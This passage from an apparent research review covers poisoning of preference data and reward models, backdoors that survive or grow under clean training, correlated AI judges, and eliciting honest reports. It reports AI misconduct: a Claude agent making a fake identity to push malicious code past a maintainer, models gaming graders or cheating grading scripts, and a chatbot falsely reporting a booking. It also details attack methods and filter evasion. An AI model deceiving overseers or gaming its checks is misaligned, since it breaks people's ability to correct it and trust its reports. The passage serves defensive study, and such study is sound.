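Over 10,000 rounds, the attack starts to cause more loss than ordinary learning does at about 100 flips if α is 1, but at about 10 if α is 0.01. A policy that focuses on rare disasters is easier to mislead because it depends heavily on feedback about a few outcomes. Ni and Lai's guarantee covers attackers who know the method, but the learner must know an upper limit on C. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighting consistently reduced the total loss.

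### Repairing demonstrations

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who watches someone make decisions, like a junior doctor observing a senior one. For each patient, the junior recommends a treatment and then sees which one the senior chooses. The junior is never told how the senior weighs benefits against side effects, and has to infer it from those choices.

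A choice counts as corrupt only if, by the senior's own standards, it is worse than what the junior recommended. The senior's mistakes therefore don't weaken the guarantee when the junior's recommendations are no better. If C is the total amount by which corrupt choices fall short of the recommendations, the junior's total loss never exceeds a constant multiple of d + C, where d is the number of features, however many patients they see. In the simpler geometric problem that Cai and colleagues use for the proof, the limit is 14dR + 6C, where R is the greatest possible length of the hidden list of weights. If d is 10 and R is 1, the limit is 140 without corruption and 200 if C is 10.

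This method also needs an upper limit on C, and an attacker who exceeds it can do permanent damage. The learner adjusts its estimate in shrinking steps whose total length is finite, which is why its losses stop growing when the demonstrations are honest. But if an attacker pushes the estimate far enough from the truth, the learner can never recover, even if all later demonstrations are honest. Cai and colleagues show that changing the step sizes can't solve this problem, and leave open whether a different method could. However, smaller steps from the start let the learner tolerate corruption up to a multiple of dR without knowing C.

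Other methods try to save the useful parts of a misleading demonstration. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) divides each demonstration into equal parts and compares each part with demonstrations that are guaranteed to be honest. It measures whether the demonstrator took the same actions in the same situations and how far apart the two paths are. A classifier uses both measures to accept or reject the part. The learner then trains a separate policy, called an option, for each stage of the task and links the options together. If a demonstrator misbehaves for 10 consecutive steps out of 100, a filter for whole demonstrations discards all 100 steps, while dividing the demonstration into ten parts loses at most 20.

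Unfamiliar behaviour isn't always wrong, so the method also accepts a rejected part if it earns nearly as much reward as the honest demonstrations. This requires developers to measure the reward, which people who use inverse reinforcement learning usually don't know. In tests on Lunar Lander, the method identified altered parts and kept them from degrading the learner's performance. An attacker who knows the method could still evade it by spreading small changes across every part, or by making only a few changes at critical moments. Dasgupta hoped to reduce the second problem by combining the two measures.

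Neither method protects much against the residents of the quiet street who take a detour to hide a shortcut. If most of them do it, C is large, and the developers could recognise the detours only if they had trips along that street that were guaranteed to be honest.

### Finding the false labels

One defence is to identify poisoned comparisons and delete them. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters from research on image classifiers against their backdoor attacks on DPO. One filter relied on poisoned examples standing apart from the rest in the model's internal representation of the data, but they didn't, even when 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. Another clustered the examples by their gradients, but the clusters made up mainly of poisoned examples contained only one to five examples each.

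The researchers also tried removing the tenth of comparisons that were hardest for the model to fit, expecting false labels to contradict the rest of the data. This missed most of the poison, because no honest labels contradicted it. Removing the comparisons that were easiest to fit caught 60 per cent of the poison that the attacker had selected most carefully, but missed most of the poison placed at random. An attacker who knew about this filter could place the poison at random instead, but would need perhaps eight times as many poisoned comparisons. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models wouldn't reveal the poison either if every member had learned from the same data.

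*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines the reward model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which translates that activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often recognise what these features represent. The most useful feature in this study responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

The researchers picked the features, out of 16,384, that differed most between chosen and rejected answers, asked GPT-4o which of these were relevant to safety, and kept 32. They used these to score each comparison by how much safer its chosen answer appeared than its rejected one. Removing the 4 per cent of comparisons with the lowest scores raised a small reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 92.3 to 94.2 per cent. Removing a random 4 per cent raised it to 93.0. For a model three times as large, accuracy rose from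 94.9 to 96.5 per cent.

An attacker could use the same scores to choose which labels to flip. Flipping the 0.5 per cent of labels with the highest scores cut the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1 per cent, while flipping a random 0.5 per cent had no harmful effect. Flipping the highest-scoring 5 per cent cut safety accuracy to 71.8 per cent but didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary chat, so a general test would not have detected the damage.

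In principle, the filter should catch this attack. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the comparison's score, which moves the most damaging flips to the bottom of the ranking. But Shi and colleagues tested the filter only on data without planted poison. An attacker who knew the 32 features could choose comparisons that don't involve them, or aim for something unrelated to safety, such as longer answers or praise for a brand. The filter also requires developers to decide in advance which answers are safer, so it could remove the labels of people who sincerely think a chatbot refuses too often.

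### Changing how people give feedback

Developers can also make attacks harder before the data reach the learner, for example by having different people write the prompts and rate the answers. Suppose 5 per cent of contributors to a dataset of 42,500 comparisons are working together, and the developers assign raters at random. The attackers write about 2,125 prompts containing their secret trigger, but they rate only about 106 of them. Honest annotators rate the other 2,019. If honest annotators prefer the harmless answer 70 per cent of the time, harmless answers get about 1,413 votes and harmful ones about 712, even though the attackers recognise their trigger and always vote for the harmful answer. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, no honest annotators rated the prompts containing the trigger.

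None of the studies cited here tests this separation directly, but Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack was far less efficient without a trigger in the prompts. The researchers recommend checking prompts for tampering when collecting preferences, but didn't test such checks. Separation does little against attackers who target a subject that already appears in other people's prompts, since these attackers don't need to write their own.

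Asking several people about the same pair is a more familiar safeguard. If 5 per cent of annotators are malicious and honest ones always agree, attackers control a single label 5 per cent of the time, but a majority of three only 0.7 per cent of the time. This protection is much weaker when honest annotators disagree. If each chooses A 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three will choose A 78 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with an attacker who always votes against A lowers that to 49 per cent. With three votes per pair, the same budget also covers only a third as many pairs. Asking the same person twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, is cheaper but wouldn't catch an attacker who repeats the false answer.

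Capping the number of comparisons each contributor can label would also help developers choose K, the upper limit that the mathematical defences need. If the cap is 500 comparisons and developers are confident that at most three annotators are malicious, they can set K to 1,500. No experiment cited here tests such a cap, and the cap depends on knowing who holds each account.

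## What corrupted preference models mean for human oversight

People oversee an AI system when they can find out what it does and correct it if they disapprove. Corrupted preference models could weaken both abilities. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can't check most of what AI systems produce, so learned predictors of human judgement train, grade and filter those systems for them.
2. An error in a predictor carries over into everything it grades.
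3. Developers often build other checks from the same data or the same models, so those checks may share the error.
4. A system could therefore act against people's wishes while every test of it gives good results.

None of this requires a saboteur, because honest annotators who like flattery can also give a predictor a harmful bias.

People can't check every answer. The small policy that Lyu and colleagues studied generated 174,760 answers, and a person who spent five minutes on each would need about eight working years. Checking a random sample takes far less time. If one answer in 100 is bad, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad answer. But the reader also has to recognise it, which Wen and colleagues' evaluators often failed to do. A sample of ordinary conversations is also very unlikely to contain a backdoor's secret trigger.

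Whether a predictor's error carries over to a chatbot depends on how developers use the predictor. If they use it as a reward model, the error may not reach a policy that rarely produces the rewarded behaviour, as in the experiment by Rando and Tramèr. If they use it as a filter, the error can take effect whatever the policy produces. Suppose a predictor overrates text that praises a certain brand. A chatbot that never mentions the brand won't learn to praise it. But if developers use the same predictor to select training text from the web, they will collect too many advertisements for the brand. If they use it to compare finished chatbots, they may choose the one that advertises most. The predictor's accuracy on ordinary test questions may not reveal the problem.

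### When several evaluators count as one

Adding evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of bad answers, 1 per cent of bad answers get past both when the checks' mistakes are unrelated, but 10 per cent do when the mistakes are the same.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this overlap for nine language models that labelled about 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The paper converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

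effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For nine judges, this gives 9/4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2.56. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Some of these errors may come from wrong reference labels, since nine judges' correct disagreements with a wrong label are counted as nine errors. But the judges also shared a bias toward reporting contradictions. On the items that all nine got wrong, 51 per cent of the mistakes were reports of a contradiction where the reference label was something else.

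Two evaluators can be independent with respect to one error and not another. If two companies hire different annotators, their reward models are unlikely to contain a trigger planted by the same saboteur. But both reward models may have learned to reward flattery, because both groups of annotators like it. A human evaluator and a reward model aren't independent if they rely on the same incomplete log. Once developers train a policy against an evaluator, the policy may learn to exploit that evaluator's mistakes, so an evaluator kept out of training is a better final check.

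### Rewards that a program checks

False preference labels can't corrupt a reward that doesn't depend on them. For this reason, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same problem, as essentially robust to preference poisoning when a fixed rule scores the answers. But it mentions that other researchers poisoned this kind of training in a decentralised set-up where untrusted computers generated the answers.

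An attacker can also poison the prompts. In April 2026, *Backdoors in RLVR* did this by pairing harmful requests with problems whose answers a program could check. The prompts led the model to stop as soon as it refused a request, leaving the problem unsolved. The program rewarded correct answers and ignored the rest of the text. Training therefore encouraged the model to comply with harmful requests, although nobody had tampered with the program or its answer key.

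The attack took 200 poisoned prompts, about 2 per cent of the training set, and larger datasets didn't require more. When Llama 3 8B trained on mathematics problems with the poisoned prompts included, the success rate of harmful requests with the trigger rose from 9.0 to 75.7 per cent. After training on clean problems alone, it was 10.7 per cent. The model's mathematics score was almost the same with the poison (38.1) as without it (37.9).

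Some of the effect came from the trigger itself, a long set of instructions. Adding it to harmful requests raised their success rate against an unpoisoned Qwen model from 2 to 18 per cent on one test. After poisoned training, the rate was 59 per cent. According to the paper, such long triggers are easier to detect than short ones, and RLHF was the hardest of three training methods to poison.

Developers could reject prompts that ask for anything besides the problem, or add a second check that reads the whole answer. But that check would usually be another learned predictor of human judgement, which they were trying to avoid.

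### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers usually train a model in several stages. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) found that clean training in the final stage can strengthen a backdoor that an attacker planted earlier, rather than erase it as developers might hope.

Zhang poisoned the worked examples used to train Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models would learn to call an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After this stage, the attack succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time, so a tester could easily have missed it. Zhang then applied reinforcement learning with unaltered data and rewards. The success rate rose to between 40 and 98 per cent on prompts like those in training, and to 13 to 30 per cent on others.

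The rate rose because the attacker could make the tool always return correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. For example, a model might solve a hard problem unaided once in 10,000 attempts and call the tool once in 1,000. About ten of every eleven rewarded attempts would then involve the tool, so training would make tool calls more likely. On an easy problem that the model solves half the time, only about one rewarded attempt in 500 would involve the tool. Once the model relied on the tool, the attacker could use the tool's responses to teach the model biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained even when it didn't call the tool.

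Language models that audited for this attack had a precision of only 4.5 per cent, so about 21 of every 22 alarms were false. Precision is often low when the problem is rare. An auditor that catches 90 per cent of bad conversations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good ones has a precision of about 4 per cent if one conversation in 1,000 is bad. Developers could still use such an auditor to decide which conversations people should read, but its precision doesn't show how many real cases it misses.

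Other studies also found that backdoors can survive clean training, though not in every case:

- *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted a backdoor in coding agents, which made them worse at ordinary tasks. A short period of reinforcement learning restored their performance and left the backdoor almost unchanged, so it removed a warning sign without removing the danger.
- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor survived clean later training, including DPO and reinforcement learning, when the poisoning rate was 0.1 per cent. At much lower rates, the backdoor appeared in response to at most 1.4 per cent of prompts.
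- *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports some reduction during clean fine-tuning, but also develops a way for attackers to make backdoors last longer.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean data can even bring out a backdoor that the poisoned data alone does not produce. Their poisoned examples showed a model cheating on programming tasks, always after an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Training on these examples alone left the rate of misaligned answers at about 7 per cent, similar to the rate before fine-tuning. When clean examples with an ordinary instruction made up 80 per cent of the data, the rate rose to 16 per cent after the grading-script instruction and didn't change after an ordinary one.

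Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the special instruction always occur together, and training tends to link the bad behaviour to the task. In clean examples, the task occurs without the bad behaviour, so training links the behaviour to the instruction instead. These experiments used small models and specially constructed data, so they don't show how often this happens by accident.

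Zhang recommends monitoring a model's behaviour during and after reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers interpret the changes they observe.

### AI feedback guided by written principles

Developers can also replace annotators with a language model that compares answers against written principles, which leaves a malicious annotator no labels to flip. Anthropic published such principles in January 2026, in a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Outsiders can read and object to a published text, which they can't do with the pooled preferences of anonymous annotators.

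But developers must now trust the grading model. One annotator in 1,000 who always favours flattery affects about one label in 1,000, whereas a grading model with the same bias can affect every comparison in which one answer is more flattering. Repeating the question won't reveal the bias, because the model will probably favour the same answer again. A backdoor in the grading model could also affect every comparison that contains the trigger.

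Developers also have to trust the people who wrote the text, who can't foresee every case. Anthropic's constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of listing rules. This may help in unexpected situations, but it leaves more to the model's interpretation. A principle favoring both honesty and kindness, for instance, doesn't settle whether the blunt or the tactful reply about lending money is better. The grading model will choose one anyway, and the preference of an annotator who sincerely favored tact no longer counts.

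People can check the grading model by labelling a random sample of its comparisons. This requires human annotators again, but for few enough comparisons that several people could examine each one carefully.

### Training a system to report what it knows

The chatbot that falsely reported a successful booking had access to the booking tool's error message, but the traveller didn't. Oversight would be much easier if people could ask such a system what happened and rely on the answer. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of training a system to answer reliably and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Latent facts are those that the people asking can't observe. This training is difficult because developers can reward only the answers they believe to be true.

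*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. It calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives what the system considers most likely. A football referee who relies on assistants who are right 99 per cent of the time will sometimes be honest but wrong. The paper proves that a sufficiently capable system with enough information always gives true answers when it is honest. For such a system, rewarding true answers also rewards honesty, provided the evaluator knows what is true.

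However, a system can earn the same rewards without being honest. An evaluation simulator, in their terms, gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. If a system were trained to judge computer programs using labels from an engineer who made no mistakes on the training examples, an honest system and a simulator would give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They would differ only later, on a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system would report the bug, and the simulator would call the program correct.

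The impossibility theorem has three premises:

- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess about the truth.
- The evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other circumstances.
- The training method is indifferent between all systems that perform as well as possible in training.

Under these conditions, training may produce the simulator, so no such method is certain to produce an honest system. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. The proof works because nothing in training distinguishes the two systems. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from their mistakes.

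Another theorem in the paper, more worrying for corrupted feedback, shows that every fully capable system becomes a simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict. This is because copying the mistakes earns more reward than honesty. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, since no system can predict them, but approval of flattery is predictable, as are false labels that always accompany a trigger.

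One of several possible ways around the impossibility theorem, suggested by Friedl and colleagues, is to base feedback partly on a system's internal workings, since the theorem covers only methods that depend on behaviour. But such feedback would have to be reliable, and the internal method Wen and colleagues tried was not.

Real training methods may also favour either honest answers or the simulator. Training could favour honesty if honest answers are easier to learn than a detailed model of the evaluator's blind spots. It could also favour the simulator, particularly in a language model that has already learned a lot about what people believe. The theorem doesn't determine which is more likely, and only experiments could settle it.

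Developers can also give evaluators more information. For example, they might plant subtle bugs in programs so that evaluators know the right answer even when an ordinary reviewer would be fooled. This would penalise a system that simulated the ordinary reviewer. But a system that simulated the better-informed evaluators would still pass, and it would be wrong about bugs that nobody had planted or found.

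In their mathematics, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables. But a very capable system might use concepts that people lack, and then it isn't clear what an honest answer to a human question would be.

### How serious the problem is

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned in his November 2026 lectures in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), by "takeover" he means a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and people who want to stop them can't. Part of the concern is that RLHF rewards systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026)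 also reports his warning that systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they expect the evaluator to look for.

Christiano cited a UK AI Security Institute test as an example of a system working against human review. In the test, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public site. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second identity that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code.

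In an interview titled *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Patel summarises him as expecting better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but giving no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. These estimates also depend on how fast AI improves and how well companies protect their models, so they don't measure how often preference models are corrupted.

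Evidence is mixed on whether training for high scores changes what a model aims at. Apollo Research and OpenAI designed a test in which a model learns what its grader likes and what some other authority likes, such as its users or the law. Researchers then check whether models with more reinforcement learning favour the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This counterexample covers only one family of models, and only rewards that a program checks, not rewards based on human approval.

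There is also good reason to think outsiders would struggle to poison current systems. RLHF is harder to poison than other methods, and many of the stronger attacks relied on the attacker seeing the whole dataset or on nobody checking the prompts. No study cited here found deliberately planted labels in a commercial system, although outsiders can't inspect the data.

Poisoning is difficult, which is reassuring about saboteurs but not about errors that honest people introduce. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, involved no attacker. Evaluators' blind spots will probably matter more as people give AI systems work that is harder to check.

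### What regulators require of feedback data

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating feedback data. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, its data quality rules cover annotation and labelling, and it calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate. These duties don't apply yet. Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document where their training data came from and how they selected it, and give this information to regulators on request. Neither set of rules limits how many labels one contributor may supply or specifies how developers should test a reward model.

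Documentation would help an auditor find out who wrote the prompts, who labelled the answers and whether the same person did both. But Clarke and colleagues' results show that auditing datasets one at a time can miss a backdoor. An auditor could train a model on the poisoned examples alone, see almost no effect, and approve them. The clean examples would pass as well. The auditor would have to test a model trained on both to find the backdoor.
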